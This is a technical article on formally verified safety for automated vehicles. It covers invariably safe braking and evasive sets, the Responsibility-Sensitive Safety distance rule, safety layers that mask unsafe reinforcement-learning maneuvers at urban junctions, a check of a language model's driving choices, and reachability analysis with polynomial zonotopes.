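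The formula for t_eva is optimistic in that it leaves out the time needed to straighten up. After accelerating sideways at a constant 8 m/s² for 3.75 m, the car would still have 7.7 m/s of lateral speed to lose. Pek and Althoff's computation of the sets does not include finding a drivable trajectory, so a planner has to do that separately.

In a bend, tires have to keep the car on the curve as well as brake it. Pek and Althoff first compute the highest speed at which the car can follow the bend,

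$$v_{\text{crit}}=\sqrt{r\,a_{\text{lat}}},$$

where r is the smallest radius in that section of the lane. They exclude all states above this speed or above the legal limit. At lower speeds, the braking that remains is

$$a(v)=a_{\max}\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{v^2}{v_{\text{crit}}^2}\right)^2}.$$

With a radius of 50 m and limits of 8 m/s² in both directions, v_crit is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car can still brake at 7.0 m/s², and the safe distance behind a stopped car rises from 16.2 to 17.9 m. At 72 km/h, the car cannot brake and still follow the bend. Following the bend also leaves less sideways acceleration for a swerve.

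### What the approximation leaves out and what it costs

The computed set is the union of the braking set and the evasive set. Every state in it is safe under the assumptions, but it is an under-approximation because it leaves out safe states from which a car can escape only by braking and steering at once.

To see how much of the exact invariably safe set the union leaves out, Pek and Althoff compared the union with an over-approximation, outside which no collision-free maneuver exists. The boundary of the exact set must be between the boundaries of these two sets, which were at most 3.1 m apart in an overtaking scenario, less than the length of a typical car. Computing the over-approximation took about 1 s for each position along the road. Computing the union, including the check of the final state, took less than 0.3 ms.

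The algorithm is this fast because it divides each lane into sections between consecutive vehicles and performs a fixed number of calculations per section. Doubling the number of vehicles therefore roughly doubles the work, and a computer can process the sections in parallel. The 0.3 ms does not include the time needed to predict the occupancy sets.

### Testing plans against the sets

In the overtaking scenario, the ego vehicle passes a slower car and has to fit in behind another car, which starts 43.8 m along the road at 11.1 m/s. Pek and Althoff compared two collision-free plans, each 3.5 s long. The first ends in the invariably safe set, at 37.2 m with a speed of 10.3 m/s, but the second ends outside it, at 39.9 m with a speed of 11.1 m/s.

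A calculation for a straight road shows why. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from the start, it stops with its center at 51.5 m. Both cars are 3 m long, so the center of the ego vehicle must stop before 48.5 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, it can stop at 46.9 m under the first plan, but only at 50.9 m under the second. In Pek and Althoff's simulation of what happened after the 3.5 s, the ego vehicle could stop without hitting the car ahead only under the first plan.

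In a second example, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle on a highway. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the other car at 13.5 m/s, with its center 15 m ahead, which leaves a gap of 12 m. By the formulas above, braking requires a gap of 19.6 m and swerving 11.5 m, so the ego vehicle is in the safe set only because it can change lanes. Pek and Althoff also computed the *time-to-react*, which is how long the ego vehicle can continue as planned before it leaves the set. This was 0.15 s, so the ego vehicle must swerve as soon as the other car brakes. A planner found a trajectory into the left lane. When Pek and Althoff blocked that lane with a stationary obstacle, the only remaining option was the shoulder, which the ego vehicle would need legal permission to use.

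Pek and Althoff considered a T-junction where it was still undecided whether the ego vehicle would turn right or go straight on. They computed a safe set for each route and kept only the states in both. A plan that ends in one of these states is safe whichever route the vehicle takes.

Pek later used the sets to restrict a reinforcement learning agent that chose between keeping its lane and changing to the left or right. Its reward depended only on how close it was to its desired speed, so crashes were not penalized. In ten simulated highway scenarios with about 50 other vehicles each, the restricted agent made 143 decisions per scenario and never caused a collision, at an average speed of 17.3 m/s. Without the restriction, the same agent collided in nine of the ten scenarios, on average after a third of the simulated time. This agent relied on the safe sets to avoid collisions, but one trained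 with a crash penalty might have collided less often without them.

### The distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A similar formula is central to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by highway traffic can't stop others from driving into it. Much like legal safety, RSS therefore aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident. RSS remains in use, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to assess offloaded autonomous driving services.

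For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum distance in RSS is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right).$$

The response time ρ corresponds to δ, and a_acc is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time. The rear car then brakes with at least a_min,brake, while the leader brakes with at most a_max,brake.

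| Part of the distance | Braking set | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rear car brakes | δv | ρv + ½·a_acc·ρ² |
| While the rear car brakes | v²/2a | (v + ρ·a_acc)²/2a_min,brake |
| Subtracted for the leader | v_lead²/2a_lead | v_lead²/2a_max,brake |

If a_acc is zero and the braking rates are the same, the two formulas are identical. RSS allows for the rear car still accelerating when the leader begins to brake, in which case the rear car travels further during the response time and then brakes from a higher speed. An acceleration of 3 m/s² increases the distance in the earlier example from 11.9 m to 13.6 m. This allowance matters less for the braking set because the ego vehicle follows a verified plan up to the point where the distance applies.

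The rear car's braking rate has a larger effect. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) interprets a_min,brake as the hardest braking that is still comfortable and a_max,brake as emergency braking. If comfortable braking means 4 m/s², the distance in the example doubles to 27.3 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave regulators to set the values and note that these values can differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads.

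RSS and the braking set also define the leader's braking rate differently. In RSS, a_max,brake is the hardest braking that one can reasonably expect, which may be less than the car can physically do. If the leader brakes harder than that in a dangerous situation, the rear car may still hit it, although the leader is then responsible for the accident. The braking set is meant to prevent that collision too, provided that a_lead is the leader's physical maximum.

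RSS also specifies what to do when the distance becomes too small, for example because another car has cut in. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time and must then brake at a_min,brake or harder, even if its driver did nothing wrong. If the cars collide, any driver who failed to respond as required is responsible, so both drivers can be at fault.

In their proof of the distance formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the rear car brakes less hard than the leader. Koopman and colleagues pointed out that without this assumption, the formula misses collisions that happen while both cars are still braking, as in the example with 20 and 10 m/s. Their correction applies when the rear car has better brakes and is still faster at the end of the response time. It adds the distance lost during the response time to the distance lost from then until the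 speeds are equal, and uses this sum if it exceeds the original result. For the example, with no response time, the correction gives the same 8.3 m.

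## Masking unsafe maneuvers at urban junctions

A braking set keeps a car from running into the vehicle ahead, but it does not protect the car from vehicles that cross its lane at a junction. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022), therefore added a check for crossing traffic and masked every maneuver that failed either this check or the braking-set check. In recorded traffic from three junctions in Aachen, Germany, their agent caused no collisions but reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of the test scenarios.

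### Sixty-three maneuvers and two endings

The policy chooses a lane (change left, stay, or change right), a direction at the next junction (left, straight on, or right) and one of seven accelerations (0, ±1, ±2 or ±4 m/s²). This makes 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 maneuvers. The 64th action is a fail-safe maneuver, which stops the car along a trajectory the safety layer has already verified.

The agent chooses a maneuver based on 40 numbers, including the ego vehicle's speed, its position relative to the goal, its distance to the near and far edges of the junction, and data on up to six vehicles approaching the junction within 50 m. Besides receiving rewards for goals, crashes and timeouts, the agent loses 10 points whenever no regular maneuver passes the checks and the car has to use the fail-safe maneuver.

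The layer first discards maneuvers that make no sense, such as a change into a lane that doesn't exist, a turn that the road doesn't permit, or a second lane change during the first. If the ego vehicle approaches a T-junction from a single-lane side road, for example, it can only turn left or right, which leaves 14 maneuvers. A planner turns each remaining maneuver into a trajectory for the next 0.4 s, and the layer adds one of two endings:

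- The car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops.
- The car accelerates at 8 m/s² until it has completely left the junction, then brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops.

The second ending is necessary because braking is not always safe at a junction. Pek and Althoff prove that a standstill is safe behind a stopped vehicle in the same lane, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction may block crossing traffic. A car driving at 5.6 m/s needs about 2 m to stop, so if it brakes when its front is 1 m from the oncoming lane, it will stop with its front about 1 m inside that lane. Accelerating may then be the only way to avoid a collision. In their review of earlier methods, Wang and Althoff conclude that one junction method does not guarantee safety because it assumes that braking is always safe there.

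A car could escape in other ways, such as braking gently or swerving. Krasowski and colleagues consider only two endings to save computing time, since training requires hundreds of thousands of steps. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the layer rejects any maneuver that would be safe only with a different ending.

### Checking the lane and the junction

*Lane safety* requires the whole trajectory, including its ending, to stay inside the braking set of the current lane. If the maneuver includes a lane change, the trajectory must also stay inside the braking set of the new lane. The layer computes that set from all the vehicles in the new lane.

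For *junction safety*, the layer goes through every vehicle within 50 m of the ego vehicle. It finds all the lanes that the other vehicle could take and determines where they overlap with the ego vehicle's own lane. This overlap is the *conflict zone* C. SPOT's occupancy sets then show how soon the other vehicle could get there. If t_cz is the last time step before this earliest arrival, the layer blocks the region

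$$CO=\{(s,t)\mid t\ge t_{cz},\ \min C\le s\le \max C\},$$

where s is the position along the ego vehicle's lane. A trajectory passes if it never enters a blocked region.

The formula has no upper limit on t, so the zone stays blocked for the rest of the plan. The ego vehicle can cross before the other vehicle could arrive, or it can stop short of the zone. It can't plan to cross just behind the other vehicle, even if that vehicle will be gone a second later. It has to wait until a new check finds the zone free.

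A maneuver must pass both checks with the same ending. The layer repeats the checks at least every 0.4 s and starts them one time step (0.04 s) early, because a real car would need time to compute them. It also repeats them when a lane change ends or when the set of lanes open to the ego vehicle changes. If no maneuver passes, the car carries out the ending of its previous maneuver, which the layer has already verified.

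### A left turn, step by step

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to turn left and approaches the junction at 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) in a single lane. The conflict zone with the oncoming lane begins 3.5 m ahead and ends 11.5 m ahead, where the ego vehicle also leaves the junction. These distances apply to the ego vehicle's center and allow for its length. An oncoming car is 20 m from the zone, driving at 50 km/h. For simplicity, the example ignores how the bend limits the ego vehicle's speed.

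With the limits used earlier, the oncoming car can accelerate in the prediction at 8 m/s² up to 60 km/h, so it could reach the zone after 1.23 s. The layer therefore blocks the zone from 1.20 s, the last time step before the car could arrive. The table shows the outcome when the ego vehicle drives with each of the seven accelerations for 0.4 s and then starts one of the endings.

| Acceleration | Braking: stops after | Clearing: leaves the zone after | Passes |
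|---|---|---|---|
| −4 m/s² | 2.2 m | 1.62 s | yes |
| −2 m/s² | 2.8 m | 1.54 s | yes |
| −1 m/s² | 3.0 m | 1.50 s | yes |
| 0 m/s² | 3.4 m | 1.46 s | yes |
| 1 m/s² | 3.7 m | 1.42 s | no |
| 2 m/s² | 4.0 m | 1.39 s | no |
| 4 m/s² | 4.8 m | 1.32 s | no |

The first four maneuvers pass because the car can still stop before the zone. The other three fail with either ending because the car would stop inside the zone or leave it too late. The layer masks these three, and the policy picks from the first four or from other directions that pass.

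If the policy keeps the speed constant, the zone is less than 1.6 m away at the next decision. Even at −4 m/s², the car would need 2.2 m to stop, and it can't clear the zone in time either, so no left-turn maneuver passes. If none of the other directions passes, the car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 14 cm before the zone, and the agent loses 10 points. The agent could have avoided this by slowing down earlier, which the penalty encourages.

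If the oncoming car had been 40 m away, the zone would have stayed free until 2.40 s, and all seven maneuvers would have passed the junction check. But the lane check also applies to the road beyond the junction. After accelerating through the zone, the ego vehicle would be at almost 50 km/h and would need another 11 to 12 m to stop. If a queue of traffic began closer than that, the three faster maneuvers would still fail the lane check. Together, the two checks keep the ego vehicle from entering a junction it may not be able to leave.

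### Recorded traffic from Aachen

The test scenarios come from recordings that Bock, Krajewski and colleagues (*The inD Dataset*, 2019) made with drones hovering up to 100 m above four junctions. Filming from above avoids most occlusion, and drivers typically don't notice the drone. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), which still uses the recordings, counts 13,599 road users in them.

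Krasowski and colleagues used three of the four sites:

- Bendplatz has four arms and a priority road.
- Frankenburg has four arms, and drivers must give way to traffic from the right.
- Heckstrasse is a suburban T-junction where the main road has priority.

Each task uses a recording with one vehicle removed. The ego vehicle starts where the removed vehicle started and must reach that vehicle's final position, so a human driver has already completed every task. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and do not react to the ego vehicle.

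This produced 1,966 scenarios for Bendplatz, 1,904 for Frankenburg and 959 for Heckstrasse, or 4,829 in total. At each site, 70% of the scenarios were used for training and 30% for testing. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, which took about 24 hours with the safety layer. The baseline agent used the layer only to discard meaningless maneuvers.

The scenarios are simpler than the real traffic at these junctions. They contain no pedestrians or cyclists, although these made up more than 5,000 of the roughly 11,500 road users that Bock and colleagues counted across the four sites. The ego vehicle receives the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, and nothing blocks its view. Krasowski and colleagues also dropped scenarios that began outside the invariably safe set, and those in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego vehicle during the first planning cycle. The first safety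 check could not have included such a vehicle. Both exclusions fit the proof, which requires a safe starting state and a complete list of nearby vehicles, but a real car can't exclude these situations.

They left out the fourth site, a T-junction at Neuköllner Strasse with two lanes in each direction on the main road, because the agent with the safety layer mostly stopped there and could not reach the goal. The published success rates therefore exclude the site where the method worked worst. They attribute the stopping to the layer ignoring traffic signs and lights. According to Bock and colleagues, none of the four junctions has traffic lights, so the layer's lack of right-of-way rules is the more likely reason.

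### No collisions, but few completed trips

Krasowski and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two checks. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached its goal and, in parentheses, the share that ended in a collision. The collision figures exclude collisions that they attribute to other vehicles.

| Site | Baseline | Lane check only | Junction check only | Both checks |
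|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% (4.1%) | 75.8% (1.9%) | 43.3% (4.5%) | 29.9% (0.0%) |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% (7.2%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 25.3% (0.0%) |
| Heckstrasse | 75.0% (1.4%) | 71.2% (2.4%) | 51.7% (2.4%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

The agent with both checks was the only one that caused no collisions in about 1,450 test scenarios across the three sites. This is expected from the proof, since a car needs the lane check to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead and the junction check to avoid driving into crossing traffic.

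Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the lane check improves performance and reduces collisions. This is true at Bendplatz and Frankenburg, where the agent with the lane check reached its goal about 10 percentage points more often than the baseline and collided less. They suggest that the agent learned better because it had fewer and safer actions to choose from.

At Heckstrasse, however, the same agent did worse than the baseline on the test set, which contains only about 288 scenarios. The percentages correspond to 7 collisions instead of 4, and 205 goals reached instead of 216. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the agent with the lane check did slightly better than the baseline on the training scenarios from this site, so the lane check had no clear effect there.

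The paper also reports that the junction check alone slightly increased collisions, but at Frankenburg it reduced them from 7.2% to 4.9%. The results appear to come from one agent of each type per site, so they don't show how much the numbers would vary between training runs.

The drawback of the junction check is much clearer. Adding it to the lane check reduced the share of completed trips at Bendplatz from 75.8% to 29.9%, and the drop at Heckstrasse was almost as large. The baseline also failed to reach its goal in a quarter to more than half of the scenarios, so the safety layer does not account for all of the incomplete trips.

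### Why the agent waits

In her dissertation, Krasowski explains that the ego vehicle waits until the junction is certain to be free, because the junction check ignores right of way. If the ego vehicle is on a priority road and a car is waiting in a side street, 2 m from the conflict zone, the prediction allows that car to accelerate at 8 m/s² at any moment and reach the zone in 0.7 s. The ego vehicle needed at least 1.3 s to get through in the left-turn example, so here it would have to stop for a driver who is waiting for it to pass. Two cars with this safety layer could wait for each other.

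Krasowski and colleagues propose adding urban traffic rules to the verification and report that preliminary experiments at Neuköllner Strasse support this. If the car in the side street were assumed to give way, the conflict zone would stay free and the ego vehicle could drive on. The guarantee would then depend on other drivers giving way, as well as on the rules already assumed.

They also propose a better fail-safe planner, because the current one is designed for comfort, which limits how quickly it can react when a human driver breaks a rule. They plan to use a more thorough verification method, which would reject fewer safe maneuvers but was too slow for training. They add that before the method could work on real roads, it would have to cover pedestrians, cyclists and all urban traffic rules, and the program would have to run faster.

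An earlier masking method gets cars through junctions more quickly in exchange for a weaker safety guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) studies left turns at a simulated T-junction with pedestrians, sensor errors and buildings that hide approaching cars. Before training, a program calculates the probability that the car will reach its goal safely for each of four accelerations in about 23 million combinations of positions and speeds. The policy may choose only accelerations whose probability is above a set threshold. If there are none, the car takes the one with the highest probability.

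The masked policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. In the busiest scenario, the learned policy was about twice as fast as one based on fixed rules. But the simulated road users followed the same model that the program used to calculate the probabilities, so the test doesn't show what would happen if real drivers behaved differently.

### The earlier highway version

The junction method extends the highway method that Krasowski, Wang and Althoff published in 2020. The highway policy chooses only between changing left, changing right and staying in the same lane. For each option, the safety layer plans a trajectory of up to 2.7 s, adds full braking at the end and checks the result against SPOT's occupancy sets. If no option passes the check, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. Because it can do this indefinitely, the fallback is simpler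 than is possible at a junction.

The agents were trained and tested on recorded traffic from six locations on German highways. Agents with the safety layer caused no collisions and reached their goals in 75.4% or 87.5% of the test scenarios, depending on the type of neural network. Agents without the layer reached their goals in 95.0% or 97.1% and collided in about 1%. The safety layer reduced completed trips much less than at the Aachen junctions, which fits the finding that the junction check causes most of the reduction at Aachen.

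The layer's main drawback on the highway was computing time. Each training step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, because the layer has to plan and check a trajectory for every option. Agents with the layer needed only a third as many steps, so training took about 16 times as long overall. Agents that had trained without the layer caused no collisions once it was added, and still reached their goals in 87% of the scenarios. Removing the layer from agents that had trained with it led to collisions in about a quarter of the scenarios, because these agents had never experienced dangerous situations.

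### Checking a language model's decisions

A safety layer can also check decisions that don't come from reinforcement learning. In *SanDRA*, Yuanfei Lin, Sebastian Illing and Matthias Althoff give a large language model a written description of the traffic and ask it to rank its three best actions. Each action combines a change of speed with a choice of lane. A program translates the top-ranked action into temporal logic and computes which states the car could reach while carrying it out and avoiding all other vehicles. If this set becomes empty before the end of the planning horizon, the action can't be carried out safely, and the program tries the next one.

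A set that never becomes empty does not guarantee that a drivable trajectory exists, because the set is an over-approximation. A planner still has to find such a trajectory inside it. If no action works, a fail-safe trajectory is available.

In one example, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o was instructed to "drive faster" as the car approached a junction with traffic lights in a German city. Its first choice, accelerating and moving to the right lane, failed because the reachable set became empty after 2.4 s, when the vehicle ahead could block all the remaining space. Its second choice, changing lanes at constant speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues also required the car to keep a safe distance, stay within the speed limit and not brake hard without reason, no action passed, so the car used its fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

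*SanDRA* also tests its method in a highway simulation, with 30 runs at each of three traffic settings. In the most difficult setting, DiLu, an existing system that also relies on a language model, completed 53.3% of its runs without a collision. *SanDRA*'s method completed 73.3% when it predicted only the most likely movements of other vehicles. With set-based prediction, it completed every run in all three settings. The car needed the fail-safe maneuver in 4% to 8% of time steps, or about 26% when the check included the three traffic rules. One reason is that many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

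The safety check took 0.033 s on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 s to answer and a small model running locally took 0.67 s. Even checking all 12 possible actions was faster than waiting for the language model.

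## Reachable sets that keep track of the action

The masking layer for junctions checks its maneuvers one by one, which is impossible when the policy can output any acceleration and steering angle within a range. Kochdumper and colleagues instead compute one reachable set for all actions. They write it as a formula in which the action is a variable, so a program can insert any action and obtain all the states that action can lead to.

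### From intervals to polynomial zonotopes

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and the policy can choose any constant acceleration from −2 to 2 m/s² for the next second. If the acceleration is 2α, with α between −1 and 1, the car covers 10 + α meters and reaches a speed of 10 + 2α m/s.

The simplest description of the outcome is an *interval* for each quantity, here 9 to 11 m and 8 to 12 m/s. The two intervals form a box that includes impossible combinations, such as 9 m at 12 m/s, and doesn't show which acceleration leads to which outcome.

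A *zonotope* keeps this connection. It consists of a center c and several vectors g_i, the *generators*, each multiplied by its own factor:

$$\mathcal Z=\Bigl\{c+\sum_i \alpha_i\,g_i \;\Big|\; \alpha_i\in[-1,1]\Bigr\}.$$

In the example, the center is (10, 10) and the only generator is (1, 2), so the zonotope is a line segment from (9, 8) to (11, 12). If the car's measured position can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, a second generator (0.5, 0) with its own factor β widens the segment into a parallelogram. Setting α to 0.5 and leaving β free gives the outcomes of accelerating at 1 m/s², which are distances of 10 to 11 m at a speed of 11 m/s.

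Zonotopes have straight edges and no dents, but many reachable sets are curved. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² after the first second. With speed v, it needs v²/16 meters to stop, so it comes to rest at

$$10+\alpha+\frac{(10+2\alpha)^2}{16}=16.25+3.5\,\alpha+0.25\,\alpha^2 .$$

The possible pairs of speed and stopping point form a slight curve from (8, 13) to (12, 20). The point halfway between its ends is (10, 16.5), but a car at 10 m/s stops at 16.25 m, so the set is not convex. A *polynomial zonotope* can describe this curve exactly because it also allows powers and products of the factors. The curve is then (10, 16.25) + (2, 3.5)α + (0, 0.25)α².

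*Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) introduced polynomial zonotopes in a format that reserves a generator for every possible combination of factors up to a chosen degree. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) presents a format that stores only the combinations that occur. For one set with 20 factors, this reduces the number of generators from 30,045,015 to one.

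### Factors for the action and factors for noise

The full definition has two sums:

$$\mathcal{PZ}=\Bigl\{c+\sum_{i}\Bigl(\prod_{k}\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Bigr)g_i+\sum_j\beta_j\,d_j \;\Big|\; \alpha_k,\beta_j\in[-1,1]\Bigr\}.$$

The exponents E_ki are whole numbers, and g_i and d_j are generators. Kochdumper and Althoff call the α's *dependent factors* because one α can appear in several terms, so changing it changes all of them. The β's are *independent factors*, and each multiplies only one generator.

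In the safety layer, the α's stand for the action, which the policy chooses, and the β's stand for noise, measurement errors and approximation errors, which nobody controls. An action is therefore safe only if the car stays clear of the obstacle for every possible value of the β's.

Inserting an action gives a correct result only if each step of the calculation keeps track of the factors α. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) defines an operation as *dependency-preserving* if inserting values for the factors after the operation gives a set that contains the true result.

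This fails in one of their examples, where a program doubles the square of a number x between −1 and 3. The result is between 0 and 18. If the program stores only the ends of each range, it has to estimate the result for x = 2 from its position, three quarters of the way from −1 to 3. The same position between 0 and 18 is 13.5, but the true answer is 8. A polynomial zonotope avoids the error by writing x as 1 + 2α and the result as 2 + 8α + 8α². The value x = 2 corresponds to α = 0.5, which gives 8.

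A reachability algorithm built from dependency-preserving operations is provably dependency-preserving itself. This means the reachable set can be computed once for a whole set of starting states. Inserting the factors of a single starting state into the result then gives a set that contains every state the system could reach from there.

### Adding the action to the state

That theorem concerns starting states, but the safety layer needs to insert actions. Kochdumper and colleagues solve this by making the action part of the state. They extend the equations of motion to

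$$\begin{bmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot u\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}f(x,u,w)\\ 0\end{bmatrix},$$

where x is the original state, u the action and w the noise. The zero means that the action stays constant. The starting set combines the car's current state with all permitted actions, so the factors of the starting state are now the factors of the action.

The next task is to propagate this set through time. A car's equations contain sines and cosines of its heading, and exact reachable sets generally can't be computed for such equations. The algorithm, *conservative polynomialization*, replaces the equations with a polynomial approximation and adds an *error set* that contains every possible approximation error. It computes a new polynomial for each short time step.

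The error depends on where the system can go during the step, which depends on the error. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess of the error, enlarges it slightly and computes which states the system could reach if the guess were right. It then calculates the largest error over those states. If this error fits inside the enlarged guess, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the algorithm tries again with a larger guess. In Kochdumper and Althoff's tests, this took one to three rounds per step.

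The algorithm then computes the reachable set at the end of the step, which becomes the starting set for the next one. To cover the time between two steps, it widens the set from the start of the step by the farthest any trajectory can move during the step. Althoff explains that this extra width hardly accumulates because the algorithm does not use the widened sets to compute the next step.

The layer can divide the planning horizon into segments and add a new set of action factors at the start of each, because holding one action for the whole horizon would often leave the car without a safe option. In a comparison by Kochdumper and colleagues, just two segments gave a larger choice of final states than an action that varied as a quadratic function of time. The layer can also include a feedback controller that corrects deviations from the plan, which limits how far noise can spread the states.

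### An example by hand

Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the method with an abstract system that has two state variables and a two-part action:

$$\dot x_1=4+2x_2u_1+w_1,\qquad \dot x_2=1.7+u_1u_2 .$$

Both state variables start at zero, the noise w₁ stays within ±0.01, and the action stays constant for one second. The permitted actions are u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂, so u₁ ranges from −1 to 0 and u₂ from 0 to 2.

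This system is simple enough to solve exactly. Since the action is constant, x₂ grows at a constant rate and ends at

$$x_2=1.7+u_1u_2=1.2+0.5\alpha_1-0.5\alpha_2+0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2 .$$

At time t, x₂ is (1.7 + u₁u₂)t. Inserting this into the equation for x₁ and integrating over one second gives 4 + 1.7u₁ + u₁²u₂ plus the noise, or

$$x_1=3.4+0.25\alpha_1^2(1+\alpha_2)+0.35\alpha_1-0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2+0.25\alpha_2+0.01\beta .$$

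The paper prints the same formula for x₂. For x₁, three coefficients differ:

| Term in x₁ | Exact solution | Printed set |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| α₁α₂ | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The differences are consistent with rounding and with the algorithm's error set, which becomes part of the β term. For any action, the two slightly different coefficients shift x₁ by at most 0.02, and the noise adds at most 0.01. The printed set has a margin of 0.1, so it contains every true outcome of every action.

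### From an obstacle to a condition on the action

The obstacle in the example consists of all points that satisfy both

$$4x_1+x_2\ge 14\quad\text{and}\quad x_1+4x_2\ge 8 .$$

Each inequality describes a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a straight line. Their overlap is a wedge that opens to the upper right from a corner at (3.2, 1.2). A point is outside the wedge if it violates at least one of the inequalities. The table shows where three actions lead, ignoring noise.

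| Action (u₁, u₂) | Final point | 4x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 4x₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (2.3, 1.7) | 10.9 | 9.1 | passes on the left |
| (−1, 2) | (4.3, −0.3) | 16.9 | 3.1 | passes below |
| (−0.35, 1) | (3.53, 1.35) | 15.5 | 8.9 | inside the obstacle |

Inserting the printed set into the two inequalities gives a condition for all actions at once. For the first half-space,

$$4x_1+x_2=14.8+\alpha_1^2(1+\alpha_2)+1.86\alpha_1-1.46\alpha_1\alpha_2+0.5\alpha_2+0.4\beta .$$

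This has to stay below 14 even in the worst case, β = 1. Moving the constants to the right leaves an inequality that contains only the action:

$$\alpha_1^2(1+\alpha_2)+1.86\alpha_1-1.46\alpha_1\alpha_2+0.5\alpha_2\le -1.2 .$$

The second half-space gives

$$0.25\alpha_1^2(1+\alpha_2)+2.34\alpha_1+1.51\alpha_1\alpha_2-1.75\alpha_2\le -0.3 .$$

An action is safe if it satisfies the first inequality *or* the second.

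Allowing for the worst β effectively moves the obstacle's edges outward. The limit of 14 drops to 13.6 and the limit of 8 drops to 7.9, which moves the corner from (3.2, 1.2) to (3.1, 1.2). This margin excludes a few harmless actions. With u₂ = 1, for instance, the exact solution allows u₁ up to −0.545, but the printed set only up to −0.565.

In general, if the obstacle consists of all points x with a_l·x ≤ b_l for every edge l, an action is safe if at least one edge satisfies

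$$a_l\cdot c+\sum_i\Bigl(\prod_k\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Bigr)a_l\cdot g_i-\sum_j\lvert a_l\cdot d_j\rvert> b_l .$$

The last sum is the distance by which noise and errors push the edge outward. For a rectangular obstacle such as a parked car, the four edges correspond to staying behind it, ahead of it, to its left or to its right.

The action has to satisfy such a condition for every obstacle and every time interval in which the reachable set touches that obstacle. One edge per obstacle and interval is enough. In the worked example, it's enough to check the final moment, because 4x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 4x₂ both grow throughout the second, whatever the action.

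The state describes only the car's center, so the layer must also account for the car's length and width. Treating every point of the car's body as noise would be safe but would push the edges out much too far. Kochdumper and colleagues instead add factors for the body and then eliminate those factors from the inequalities.

The paper's illustration of this step contains an error. It requires α₁ + α₂ + (1 + α₁²)α₃ ≤ 1.5 for every α₃ between −1 and 1. The worst case is α₃ = 1, so the condition should be α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. The paper prints this inequality with the opposite sign. Its conditions would allow α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5, but the left side of the requirement can then reach 3.5. The error doesn't affect the proof for a single point, but a program that copied it could approve unsafe actions.

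### What plain zonotopes lose

A plain zonotope cannot represent terms such as α₁α₂ or α₁². A program therefore replaces each product with a new independent factor, which removes the link between that term and the action.

Kochdumper and Althoff show the effect with the equation ẋ = −x + x², where x starts between −1 and 1. Leaving out the error set, one step of one second gives

$$0.368\,\alpha+0.632\,\alpha^2,$$

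which ranges from −0.054 to 1. A zonotope treats α² as a separate quantity between 0 and 1, so the range becomes −0.368 to 1. Reaching −0.368 would require α to be −1 while its square is 0.

For the obstacle in the worked example, the polynomial inequalities allow about 46% of the permitted actions, and the zonotope version allows about 10%. If the three product terms in the printed set (α₁α₂, α₁² and α₁²α₂) become independent factors, the smallest worst-case value of 4x₁ + x₂ is 16.3, above the limit of 14. The layer would therefore find no action that passes on the left, although the action (−1, 0) gives 10.9 when the product terms are kept. Some actions that pass below would remain, and these are still safe. Kochdumper and colleagues offer this replacement as an option because linear conditions make it much faster to find the nearest safe action.

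A program that uses zonotopes can split the set to recover accuracy and continue with each piece separately. Althoff tested this on a biological model with nine state variables. A linear approximation with plain zonotopes ended up with 98 sets computed in parallel and took 18,316 s, while the polynomial method with polynomial zonotopes needed no splitting and took 1,180 s. Plain zonotopes can be faster when no splitting is done. In a test by Kochdumper and Althoff on an oscillator with two state variables, plain zonotopes took 9.3 s and the newer polynomial zonotopes took 16.5 s, but only the newer ones were accurate enough to prove that the system stays in its cycle.

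### The cost of more state variables

The computing effort grows at most with the fifth power of the number of state variables n, so doubling n can multiply the effort by 32. Althoff derives this bound from the operation that squares a set. The number of generators is proportional to n, so there are about n² products of two generators. Each product takes about n² operations, and the program repeats the calculation for each of the n state variables.

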